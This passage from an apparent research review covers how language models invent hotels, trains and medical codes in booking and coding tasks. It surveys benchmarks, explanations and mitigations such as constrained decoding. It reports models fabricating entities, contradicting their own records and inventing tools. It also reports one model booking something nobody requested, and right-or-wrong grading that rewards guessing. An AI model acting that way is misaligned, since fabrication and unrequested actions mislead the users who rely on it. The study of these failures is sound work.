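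On the standalone questions, most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1, regardless of size. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly above 0.70 because it often tried to write Python code instead of solving the problem. Scores were considerably lower in the dialogue version. The drop tended to be larger for small models, but it was also significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Size made only a modest difference to the average dialogue score.

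These scores measure correct reasoning, and for some tasks they reward a guess over an honest refusal. When a user asked how far a hotel was from a restaurant, Mistral Small answered about 1.5 miles, although the coordinates in its prompt put them roughly 600 metres apart. Gemini replied to a similar question that it wasn't able to calculate the distance. For this task, the score is

1 / (1 + error in metres / 500)

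Mistral Small's guess was off by about 1,800 metres but still scored 0.22, while a refusal scores zero. The average score therefore can't show which model invents less.

The researchers also read dialogue answers that were wrong even though the same model had answered the standalone question correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false closing day for La Mimosa and Qwen3 30B's invented trains both come from this set. Qwen3 235B similarly added a nonexistent 19:38 departure to the hourly trains from Cambridge to Ely. Some models called search functions they had made up, such as one for measuring the distance between two points.

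These examples show that at least one proprietary model from 2025 could contradict a record in its own prompt, but not how often it did so or whether it did so more or less often than Qwen3.

BOULDER's comparison of open-weight and proprietary models is also not quite fair, because Kartáč and colleagues ran several of the open-weight models in compressed form to save memory, including Command A and Qwen3 235B at about four bits per parameter. They acknowledge that compression can affect scores. This matters little for their main purpose, which is to compare each model with itself in two settings, but it matters more to anyone using the results to choose a model.

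### Plans in which every hotel must exist

A better measure for this question would check every venue a model names against a database. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes such a check in a set of 1,225 trip-planning requests. An agent searches databases of flights, restaurants, attractions and accommodation, then writes a plan for three, five or seven days. Under the "Within Sandbox" rule, anything in the plan that isn't in those databases counts as a hallucination, even if it really exists. According to *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026), the scoring program looks up each restaurant, attraction and accommodation under the city given in the plan. It accepts a partial match for restaurants, but a flight's number, origin and destination must all match.

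The result is hard to see in the benchmark's usual scores. "Within Sandbox" is one of eight commonsense checks, and another is that a plan must not repeat a restaurant. The micro score is the share of individual checks that plans pass, and the macro score is the share of plans that pass all eight. A plan whose only fault was an invented hotel would score 7/8, or 87.5%, on the micro measure. It would fail the macro measure, but so would a plan that repeated a restaurant.

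Xie and colleagues' best-known result is that GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan for only 0.6% of requests, but this figure also combines many kinds of failure. Recent papers that use the benchmark, such as *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) and *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), follow the same scoring scheme. *ATLAS* (2025) adds a separate "no hallucination rate", but for a version of the task that replaces the fixed databases with live Google searches.

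*WorldTravel* (2026) reports scores for newer models on 150 trips to European cities, though these scores are again for complete plans. GPT-5.2 produced a feasible plan for 32.7% of the trips and Claude Opus 4.5 for 21.3%. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.0%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro (14.7%) and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.0%). People scored 77.9% on a sample of the tasks.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence and reports the existence check separately. It tested 15 models on 800 requests for trips with flights, hotels, car hire and attractions. An agent passes the check only if every entity in its plan has a matching record, so a single invented hotel fails the whole task. A program does the matching rather than a language model judge.

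A third of the requests are impossible. Some ask for a named hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist in any of the cities on the trip, and others require a missing flight route or have too small a budget. The agent should decline these and give the right reason.

| Model | Weights | Every entity in the database | Impossible requests correctly declined | Solvable requests fully solved |
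|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | proprietary | 94.9% | 97.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 94.6% | 91.0% | 4.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | open | 92.9% | 93.6% | 17.1% |
| GLM-5 | open | 90.1% | 91.0% | 13.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 87.1% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | open | 86.9% | 87.3% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | open | 85.7% | 84.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 81.6% | 75.7% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | open | 81.2% | 73.8% | 5.8% |
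| Nova-2-Lite | proprietary | 77.5% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | proprietary | 76.2% | 86.9% | 7.5% |
| Nova-Pro | proprietary | 72.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 65.5% | 74.5% | 3.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | open | 65.3% | 61.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | open | 60.0% | 23.2% | 0.4% |

The best proprietary model, GPT-5.6, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, are practically tied on the existence check, with a gap of 0.3 percentage points, or two or three tasks out of 800. The group averages are also almost identical, at 80.2% for the four proprietary models and 81.0% for the 11 open-weight ones. The proprietary average is weak evidence about proprietary models in general, because two of the four are from Amazon's Nova range and the test included no Claude or Gemini models. Still, the results show that proprietary models do not always invent less.

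GPT-5.6 was nevertheless far better at the whole task. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely named an entity that had no record, but only 14% of its plans had workable travel times and opening hours. It also used about six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6. A customer would usually get real hotels from either model, but would get a usable itinerary less than half the time from GPT-5.6 and much less often from DeepSeek-V3.2.

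An agent can fail the existence check without inventing an entity, for example by giving the wrong departure time for a flight in the database or the wrong city for a hotel. The database's hotels are fictional, generated by a program for real cities, so an agent also fails if it names an actual hotel from memory. The 5.1% of tasks that GPT-5.6 failed is therefore an upper limit on how often its plans contained a wholly fabricated hotel, flight, car or attraction. The advantage of fictional records is that no model can have seen them in training, so an agent can pass only by using what its searches returned.

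### Proprietary models and invented medical codes

Searching made an even larger difference in a test of proprietary models only. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary that gives each medical concept an identification number. Looking up a code shows whether it exists, much as it does for a hotel in a database.

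In one version of the test, the model found the terms and wrote the codes from memory. In the retrieval version, it found the terms, a program searched the dictionary for the five closest entries, and the model picked one.

| Model | Nonexistent codes, from memory | Nonexistent codes, with retrieval | Recall, from memory | Recall, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.61% | 0% | 45.0% | 23.3% |
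| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.89% | 0.003% | 55.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.79% | 0.003% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Working from memory, each model made up at least 10% of its codes. With retrieval, the two Claude models invented one code each and GPT-5.2 invented none. Nearly all the nonexistent codes were fabricated in the strict sense, since they could never have been valid in any edition of SNOMED CT. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most versions of the test it was wrong in more than 99% of the hallucinated codes.

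Even with retrieval, the models did poorly at the task. Recall, the share of correct labels that a model found, fell for all three. The overlap between the model's labels and the correct ones rose for all three but stayed below 15%. So with retrieval, the typical error was a missing code or a real code for the wrong concept. In a hotel search, the equivalent would be replacing the invented Elm Court with Bell Hotel, which exists but doesn't match the request.

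The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used its software to help relabel the test documents. They acknowledge that this favours their product in the accuracy results, but it has little effect on judging whether a code exists.

A long number is also much harder to remember than a hotel's name, so the 11% to 18% from memory doesn't give a rate for hotels. The test is a better guide to booking references, which are equally arbitrary. It shows that leading paid models in early 2026 still invented identifiers when they had nothing to look them up in, but it doesn't compare proprietary models with open-weight ones.

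### Openness, size and date

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change what the model writes. Any real difference between open-weight and proprietary models must come from something that tends to go with openness, such as size, age, training or how researchers run the model.

Size is difficult to compare across the two groups because the owners of most proprietary models keep it secret. Comparisons within one family of models are more informative, since the maker and much of the training are the same:

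| Models compared | Measure | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Travel tasks that failed the existence check | 34.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Unsupported facts in biographies | 45% | 35% |
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | Impossible lists attempted | 50% | 80% |
| Baichuan2, 7B and 13B | Replies that HalluJudge flagged | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 and January 2024 | Replies that HalluJudge flagged | 5.5% | 8.9% |
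| GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 | Travel tasks that failed the existence check | 12.9% | 9.9% |

The GPT-OSS pair is the best evidence that size helps. OpenAI released both models together, and the larger one failed the existence check about half as often. Ravichander and colleagues also found that larger models generally hallucinated less when they had to give an answer, but saw no such pattern on requests that a model should decline. The larger Llama 2 model attempted impossible lists more often, which suggests that it might also invent a hotel when a user's search has no match.

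Model size is a poor predictor of how often models from different families pass the existence check. In the TREK results, Gemma-4-31B passed more often than GPT-OSS-120B and much more often than Qwen3-Next-80B.

Release date is no more reliable as a predictor. GLM-5 did slightly better than its predecessor, but the January 2024 version of GPT-4 had a higher rate than the version from two months earlier, according to HalluJudge, whose verdicts may not be reliable. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size and training, so even an improvement between versions can't be attributed to age alone.

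The setting often matters more than any of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented about 18% of its codes when it had no search results to choose from, but only a single code when it did. That change was bigger than any difference between the three models. In the fault-injection study, a more detailed prompt cut the rate for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, from 50% to 8%. Comparing an open-weight model that works from memory with a proprietary one that can search would mostly measure the effect of searching.

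One practical benefit of open weights for controlling invented venues is that an engineer who has tested a model on a hotel database can keep running exactly that version. The owner of a proprietary model can withdraw it, and the engineer then has to repeat the test on its replacement, which may invent more venues.

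## Why a model names a venue its database lacks

Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel in the south, and the assistant recommends Elm Court, which has no record in the database. If the prompt contained no database records, the model could draw only on its parametric memory, meaning what it absorbed in training. The error is harder to explain if the prompt contained every record, because the model had the full list and still named a hotel that wasn't on it.

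Four proposed causes of hallucination could explain why a model names a venue its database lacks: the model's memory overrides the database records, training rewards guessing, an internal signal wrongly marks a name as familiar, or the model learned the habit from dialogue data. Most of the experiments behind these explanations did not involve bookings, and some of the explanations apply only when the prompt contains no database.

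### Memory against the records

A language model picks each word using probabilities that depend on both its parameters and the prompt. If its training text often mentioned a certain Cambridge restaurant, that name may stay likely even when the prompt lists only other restaurants.

Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) set up a conflict of this kind in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*. They trained BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, to write the dialogue state for MultiWOZ conversations. When they replaced the entities in the test conversations with names from the SGD dataset that were absent from the training data, BART's joint goal accuracy fell from 56% to 27%.

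In one altered conversation, the assistant offers a guesthouse called Hotel Kings Cross, and the user accepts. BART recorded the name as "a and b guest house", a MultiWOZ guesthouse that nobody in the conversation had mentioned. It got seven other details of the stay right, including the price range and number of guests. It also correctly copied the name of an unfamiliar cinema, Cinelux Almaden, so memory didn't always override the prompt.

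This is the most direct evidence of such a conflict in task-oriented dialogue, but it comes from BART, a small, old model that was tracking the dialogue state, not writing replies. The 29-point drop also includes any errors in which BART left a slot empty or garbled a name. BART had learned its names from thousands of conversations about the same few places, whereas a general-purpose model learns them from across the web.

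If memory is the main cause, most of the unsupported venues in a model's replies should be real places that its training text mentioned often. They should be rarer when the database describes a fictional town, because the training text wouldn't mention hotels there. Memory explains fabricated venues less well, because a model can't recall a hotel that has never existed, although it could combine parts of names from its training text.

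A model can also rely almost entirely on the prompt instead of its memory. In the medical-code experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped inventing codes once it could choose from five search results. But choosing from five entries is much easier than searching a full restaurant table, so this result doesn't show how much a model would rely on a long list over its memory.

### Guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model will produce some falsehoods after this stage even if the text contains none:

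err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to sort true statements from an equal number of random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

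Hotel names fit this argument fairly well. The name "Elm Court" doesn't indicate whether such a hotel exists, so a model that has never read about it will often misclassify it, which makes err_iiv large. Plausible false hotel names also far outnumber real ones, so |V| / |E| is small.

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Much the same applies to a small guesthouse that only one local website mentions. A model should make fewer errors about a well-advertised hotel, but frequent mentions don't always prevent errors. The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), notes that models often invent scientific references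 even though real ones tend to appear in many places. It suggests that neural networks may store such titles less reliably than a database would.

The problem survives later training, which is supposed to reduce it, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. Developers who select models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

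They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

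- **t = 0:** A wrong answer costs nothing, so the expected score is p. Any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. This is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.
- **t = 0.75:** A wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

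(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. The 2026 version has 3.)

The 2026 paper also tests how scoring affects the appeal of one remedy, a consistency check. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with the check, in which each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The next table shows the shares of wrong answers, calculated from the published scores.

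| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This shows that the usual scores discourage a useful remedy, but not that they caused these models to guess. Testing that would require training copies of a model under different scoring rules.

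Incentives also don't fully explain the results. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Either the models kept a habit of guessing despite the stated rule, or they were poor at estimating their chances of being right.

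### Guessing about a hotel

When the model has no database, a request for a cheap hotel in the south is much like one of these factual questions. The model may be able to name a suitable hotel from its training data, and under right-or-wrong grading a wrong name scores no worse than no answer.

The argument is weaker when the full database is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer, but an empty result is often an answer in itself. If the records include no cheap hotel in the south, "Nothing matches" is correct and should earn full marks, while "Elm Court" is certain to be wrong. A model that reads the records correctly gains nothing by inventing a hotel, even at t = 0.

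Guessing makes more sense when the records leave a question open, such as after a timeout or when the database has no column for pets. Suppose a restaurant has a 50% chance of allowing dogs. Answering "yes" has an expected score of 0.5 at t = 0 but 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 at t = 0.75. If this account is right, models should invent more after a timeout than after a clear "no match". The rough fault-injection rates with the basic prompt show a small difference in that direction.

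MultiWOZ's Inform score can reward guessing more than right-or-wrong grading does, because a placeholder for a venue's name can earn credit whatever the name was. Tuning a model to raise this score might therefore teach it to name venues too readily. This wouldn't explain the behaviour of general-purpose models unless their developers had also tuned them on such scores.

### A signal that a name is familiar

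The third explanation comes from research on the internal activity of language models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They worked mainly with the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google.

They first asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They then recorded the model's activity at the end of each name and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into many components of which only a few are active at once. Each component received a score:

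separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Reversing the subtraction finds components that respond to unknown names. The best components worked for all four kinds of entity. One responded to Michael Jordan and LeBron James, and another responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these components affect replies, Ferrando and colleagues varied the components' strength while asking the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the "unknown" component made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost every question. Removing its direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer, and boosting the "known" component reduced them slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when the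 researchers boosted the "known" component. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The boosts were very strong, about twice the model's normal activity at that point. The experiment therefore shows that the signal can cause or prevent an invented answer, but not how often the signal goes wrong without intervention.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used a simplified copy of the model to trace how internal features influence one another, then tested the results by altering the original. By default, a group of features leads the model to decline a factual question, and features for familiar names suppress this group. The model can make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks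 the fact in question. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes, so it is hard to tell how much hallucination this mechanism explains.

In both studies, the user supplies a name and the model supplies a fact about it. When a model invents a hotel, the user has supplied an area and a price, so there is no name to recognise until the model starts writing one. The mechanism better fits questions such as whether Wagamama allows dogs, where the name is well known but the pet policy is not, a combination that could cause a misfire. GPT-4-turbo's invented answer to that question is consistent with this, but nobody has examined the model's internal activity while it answered.

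Even a perfectly accurate familiarity signal would not show whether a venue is in the prompt's database, because the signal tracks what the model learned in training. A famous Cambridge restaurant missing from the database would register as known, and Alder House would register as unknown even though it has a record and is the right recommendation. A separate mechanism would have to check the name against the prompt.

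### Unknown entities and specific answers

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, August 2026) reports that a model can have a usable signal that something is unfamiliar and still give a specific answer. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as necessary but assert only what they have grounds for. For example, someone who doesn't know exactly where a cyclist was born might say "somewhere in Australia".

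The researchers had Pythia, a set of open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". In some versions, they replaced the real name with a made-up one of a similar kind. A search of samples from the training text confirmed that the real names usually occurred at least a hundred times and the made-up ones hardly ever.

A simple classifier could distinguish real names from made-up ones using the models' internal activity. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, it ranked a real name above a made-up one more than 90% of the time. Another classifier could predict whether the next words would be specific or general. Yet when the models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters completed sentences about made-up people, they overwhelmingly named specific places.

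Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to prewritten endings. Smaller models favoured correct general endings, such as "a region in his country", while larger ones favoured wrong specific ones. Longer introductions strengthened the preference for specific endings.

A booking assistant might likewise contain a signal that it has no information about a suitable hotel and still write a name, especially after a long conversation about what the user wants. But Pythia models have had no further training as assistants, so they haven't learned to decline. Ordinary text also seldom states that someone was born in "a region in his country", so a model trained to imitate text will give that ending a low probability whatever information it has.

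A more general answer can also lead to a failed booking. An assistant might say "There are a few guesthouses in the south" instead of "Elm Court is in the south", but if the database lists no guesthouses there, the assistant still can't book one.

### Habits learned from booking conversations

A model trained on booking conversations learns what usually follows a request. If that is nearly always an offer, the model may make one even when it has nothing suitable to recommend. This explanation would apply with or without a database in the prompt, and it is consistent with the lower KB-Grounding of Llama 3's replies in failed bookings.

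The evidence for this habit is indirect. MultiWOZ includes conversations in which the clerk reports that nothing matches, so its training examples include the right response. None of the studies measures how the share of such conversations affects how often a model invents venues. The closest is the training experiment by Shim and colleagues, which measured completed bookings rather than invented venues.

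The evidence is better for a bias towards frequent names. Qian and colleagues found that Cambridge was the destination in about 50% of MultiWOZ's train conversations. If the 13 possible destinations were equally common, each would account for about 8%.

To compare slots, they calculated how evenly the values are spread:

evenness = Σ rᵢ log_R (1 / rᵢ)

Here R is the number of possible values and rᵢ is the share of value i. The score is 0 if one value accounts for everything and 1 if all values are equally common. Train destinations scored 0.753 and hotel names scored 0.743. Restaurant names were more evenly spread, at 0.877, and hotel booking days were almost perfectly even, at 0.999.

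A model can learn this imbalance. In one conversation, a user told SimpleTOD, a system based on the small 2019 model GPT-2, that they wanted to travel on Wednesday. The system recorded the day but added Cambridge as the destination, which nobody had mentioned. The standard test conversations have the same imbalance as the training data, so such guesses will often be right and the bias can go unnoticed.

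However, a frequent name in MultiWOZ usually has a record in the MultiWOZ database. The wrong destination would lead to real trains that the user doesn't want, and a memorised guesthouse would be a real one. This bias produces unsupported entities mainly when developers train a model on one database and use it with another, such as a different city's. The experiment with Llama 3 8B was a mild version of this, since the prompt omitted some of MultiWOZ's restaurants. But the model had no special training on MultiWOZ for that experiment, so it would have learned any of those names from its general training text.

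### Misreading a long list

A model with the whole database in its prompt can also misread it. It might overlook Alder House, or say the hotel is in the centre because it copied the area from the row below. These errors can occur even when memorised text has no influence and guessing is not rewarded. The user usually gets a real venue with a false detail, or is wrongly told that nothing matches.

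A model may also invent a venue because it misread the database results. If it overlooks the only suitable hotel, it may make one up, just as it might if the database had none. Counting names that are not in the database would catch an invented hotel such as Elm Court, but would not reveal that the model had overlooked a real one.

Two changes to the prompt could separate these causes. The first keeps a suitable hotel in the list and increases the number of other records from 3 to 100. If errors rise, the model is having trouble reading the list. The second keeps the list at three records but removes the suitable hotel. Such a short list is hard to misread, so any new names would point to invention.

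Existing experiments don't make this separation. Chung and colleagues compared two designs that differed in more than the number of records in the prompt. Llama 3 8B always had 70 restaurants in the main experiment, so its results can't show the effect of a shorter list.

A false detail about a real venue may also come from the model's training text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that La Mimosa was closed on Thursdays, it could have misread the opening hours in the record or repeated different ones learned in training. To test this, researchers would need to change the hours in the record and check whether the model's answer changed.

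### Tests in booking conversations

None of the four explanations has been tested directly in replies that recommend venues. The fault-injection study varied the database result and the instructions, so it shows when small models make things up but not why. The BART experiment used task-oriented dialogue but measured the dialogue state rather than the replies. The next table lists the situations each explanation covers and an experiment that could test it.

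| Explanation | No database in the prompt | Full database in the prompt | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, as the only source | Yes, in competition with the records | Replace real venues with fictional ones and count the real names that still appear |
| Rewards for guessing | Yes | Only if the records leave a question open or the model misreads them | Train copies of one model with different penalties for unsupported venues |
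| Familiarity signal | Yes, mainly for facts about a named venue | No | Record and alter the signal while the model writes a recommendation |
| Dialogue habits | Yes | Yes | Train copies of one model on different shares of "nothing matches" replies |

Of the four explanations, only the familiarity signal fails completely once the records are in the prompt. Rewards for guessing also lose most of their explanatory power, unless a model trained to guess on tests keeps guessing even when the prompt contains the answer. It might, but Kalai and colleagues used factual questions without records to consult, so their results can't show whether it does.

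The internal signals would be among the easier things to study because Ferrando and colleagues have already found them in Llama 3.1 8B, the open-weight model that did badly at filling blanks in MultiWOZ dialogues. Researchers could give the model a short list of hotels, ask for one that isn't on the list, and measure whether the "unknown" component becomes active as the model writes a name.

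## Ways to keep invented venues out of replies

An engineer can keep an invented hotel out of a reply without knowing why the model invented it. The available designs act at different points in producing the reply, and each misses different cases.

| Design | Where it acts | How an unlisted name could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | A program inserts every name | The model writes a name instead of a placeholder |
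| Constrained decoding | The model can spell only listed names | The model writes a name outside the constrained part |
| Database calls by the model | The prompt contains search results before the model replies | The model departs from the results |
| Hints and situation-specific prompts | The prompt limits what the reply should contain | The model ignores the prompt, or follows it with an invented name |
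| Explicit dialogue flows | A program chooses a ready-made sentence | The model supplies a false value for the sentence |
| Checking before sending | A program inspects the finished draft | The program fails to spot the name |

### Placeholders filled from a record

Delexicalised replies can prevent invented names in a working system, although they can also hide such names from a scoring program. Suppose a user wants a cheap hotel in the north, and the database holds the same three hotels as before.

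1. The model records the dialogue state: area = north, price = cheap.
2. A program queries the database and gets Alder House.
3. The model writes, "[hotel_name] is a [hotel_price] hotel in the [hotel_area]."
4. A program copies the values from the record: "Alder House is a cheap hotel in the north."

The model doesn't write the hotel's name, so Elm Court can't appear. But a wrong query can still produce the wrong hotel. If the model had missed price = cheap in the first step, the query would also have returned Carr Lodge, and the reply might have been "Carr Lodge is a moderate hotel in the north," which is true but isn't what the user wanted. If the model had also written "cheap" instead of the price placeholder, the reply would have called Carr Lodge cheap.

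When a query returns no results, the program has no name to insert, so it needs a separate rule for sending a "no match" reply. Hudeček and Dušek also found that models sometimes write out a name despite their instructions, and a program that only fills placeholders would pass that name on to the user.

The main drawback of placeholders is inflexibility. A reply that compares two hotels needs numbered placeholders, and the answer to a question about dogs has no placeholder if the database has no column for pets. In *Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues (2024) had their models write full replies with names because they thought placeholders would restrict the models' natural language.

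### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding limits which tokens a language model can write next. A program arranges the listed names in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two names diverge. When the model is about to name a hotel, it writes a special marker, and the program blocks every token that doesn't continue a listed name. For example, if the listed names start with "Alder", "Bell" or "Carr", the model can't start with "Elm". If "Alder House" is the only name that starts with "Alder", the model can only write "House" next. A closing marker ends the restriction.

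Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested this on recommendations of games, films and toys rather than bookings. Each model received a customer's past choices and recommended ten more items. The table gives the share of recommended items that were not in the catalogue.

| Model | Games | Films | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
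| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 61.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, constrained, with only a prompt to use the marker | 2.6% | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to use the marker, not constrained | 1.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to use the marker, constrained | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The high rates in the first two rows are unsurprising, since the catalogues held between 11,726 and 49,985 items and the models apparently had to recommend from memory. The last two rows differ only in the constraint, so they are more informative.

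The version that relied on a prompt still recommended unlisted items, probably because it often left out the marker. In a separate test, it wrote the correct number of markers in only 40% to 72% of its recommendation replies, while the trained version did so every time. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) describes the same limit in its own method, which constrains only the text between the markers. A hotel assistant could still write "Elm Court" in an ordinary sentence.

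A listed item may also be a poor choice. The best constrained version that wrote out titles included the customer's actual next choice among its ten recommendations for only 7% to 15% of customers. These rates don't apply to bookings, because predicting a purchase is much harder than finding a cheap hotel, but a booking model could also name the wrong listed venue. The constraint might make it write "Bell Hotel is a cheap hotel in the south" instead of "Elm Court is a cheap hotel in the south", which replaces an invented hotel with two false details about a real one. Building the tree from the current search results, instead of the whole database, would rule out Bell Hotel. An empty search result would again need its own rule.

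The constraint slowed the model's writing by 5% to 8%, and a catalogue of a million items took hardly longer to use than one of ten thousand. Access is a bigger obstacle, because the engineer has to control the model's choice of each token. This is straightforward with an open-weight model, but with a proprietary one it depends on what the owner allows.

Listing the permitted options in a prompt is easier but doesn't prevent the model from choosing something else. *DuIVRS-2* (2026), which describes a voice system that collects details such as opening hours, gives an example in which one version of the model was given options A, B and C but chose D.

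### Database calls by the model

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a prompting method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and calls to outside tools. Elizabeth and colleagues used it with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had four tools for listing the domains, listing a domain's slots, querying the database and generating a booking reference. When a user asks for a cheap hotel in the north, the model should identify the domain as hotels, look up the slot names, run the query and reply from the result. The correct name is then in the model's prompt, but the model can still reply with a different one.

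In 1,000 simulated MultiWOZ dialogues, GPT-4 succeeded in 43.6% and GPT-3.5 in 28.2%. A system with handwritten rules and reply templates succeeded in 83.8%. Part of this gap came from the simulated user, a program that sometimes misunderstood the models and repeated its requests. The GPT-4 dialogues cost about $2.26 each in OpenAI fees, compared with 6 cents for GPT-3.5.

Twenty volunteers then talked to either the rule-based system or the GPT-3.5 version, for a total of 95 dialogues with each.

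| | Rule-based system | GPT-3.5 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 83.8% | 28.2% |
| Success according to human users | 60.00% | 50.52% |
| Satisfaction of human users | 54.10% | 65.47% |

The difference in human-rated success is only nine dialogues, which could be chance. Still, users were more satisfied with a system that was no better at the task and may well have been worse. Elizabeth and colleagues attribute this to the system's wording, which was confident, polite and fluent even when it hadn't found what the user wanted.

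User ratings are therefore a poor safety check. A company that chose between these systems by user satisfaction would pick the one with the lower success rate. Asking users about success wouldn't solve the problem, because the volunteers judged success themselves and could have counted an invented hotel as a success if it seemed to meet every requirement.

The researchers also read samples of the simulated dialogues and describe several kinds of unsupported content:

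- GPT-3.5 searched for trains using a slot called "time", which the database doesn't have. In another search, it entered "after 16:30" as the departure station.
- It told users that only one option existed when the database held several. The query tool returned a single record by default, and the model rarely asked for more. The claim was false, but the tool's design was partly to blame.
- It sometimes issued a booking reference when the user had only asked for information. The number came from the tool, so the model hadn't made it up, but nobody had requested the booking.

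None of the published examples in the ReAct study contains an invented venue, but the study didn't count invented venues, so it can't show how well ReAct prevents them. InstructTODS, which also queries the database before replying, reduced hallucinated entities but didn't eliminate them.

Newer agents still have trouble matching their words to their actions. Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), in *CRAB-Bench*, gave four models 200 trips to book, each with two flights, a hotel and an attraction. Fixed rules compared what the agent had told the user with what it booked. With simulated users designed to behave like real ones, the agents' factuality scores were:

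| Model | Factuality | Trips booked correctly, with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.4% | 61% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 91.1% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 88.7% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 32% |

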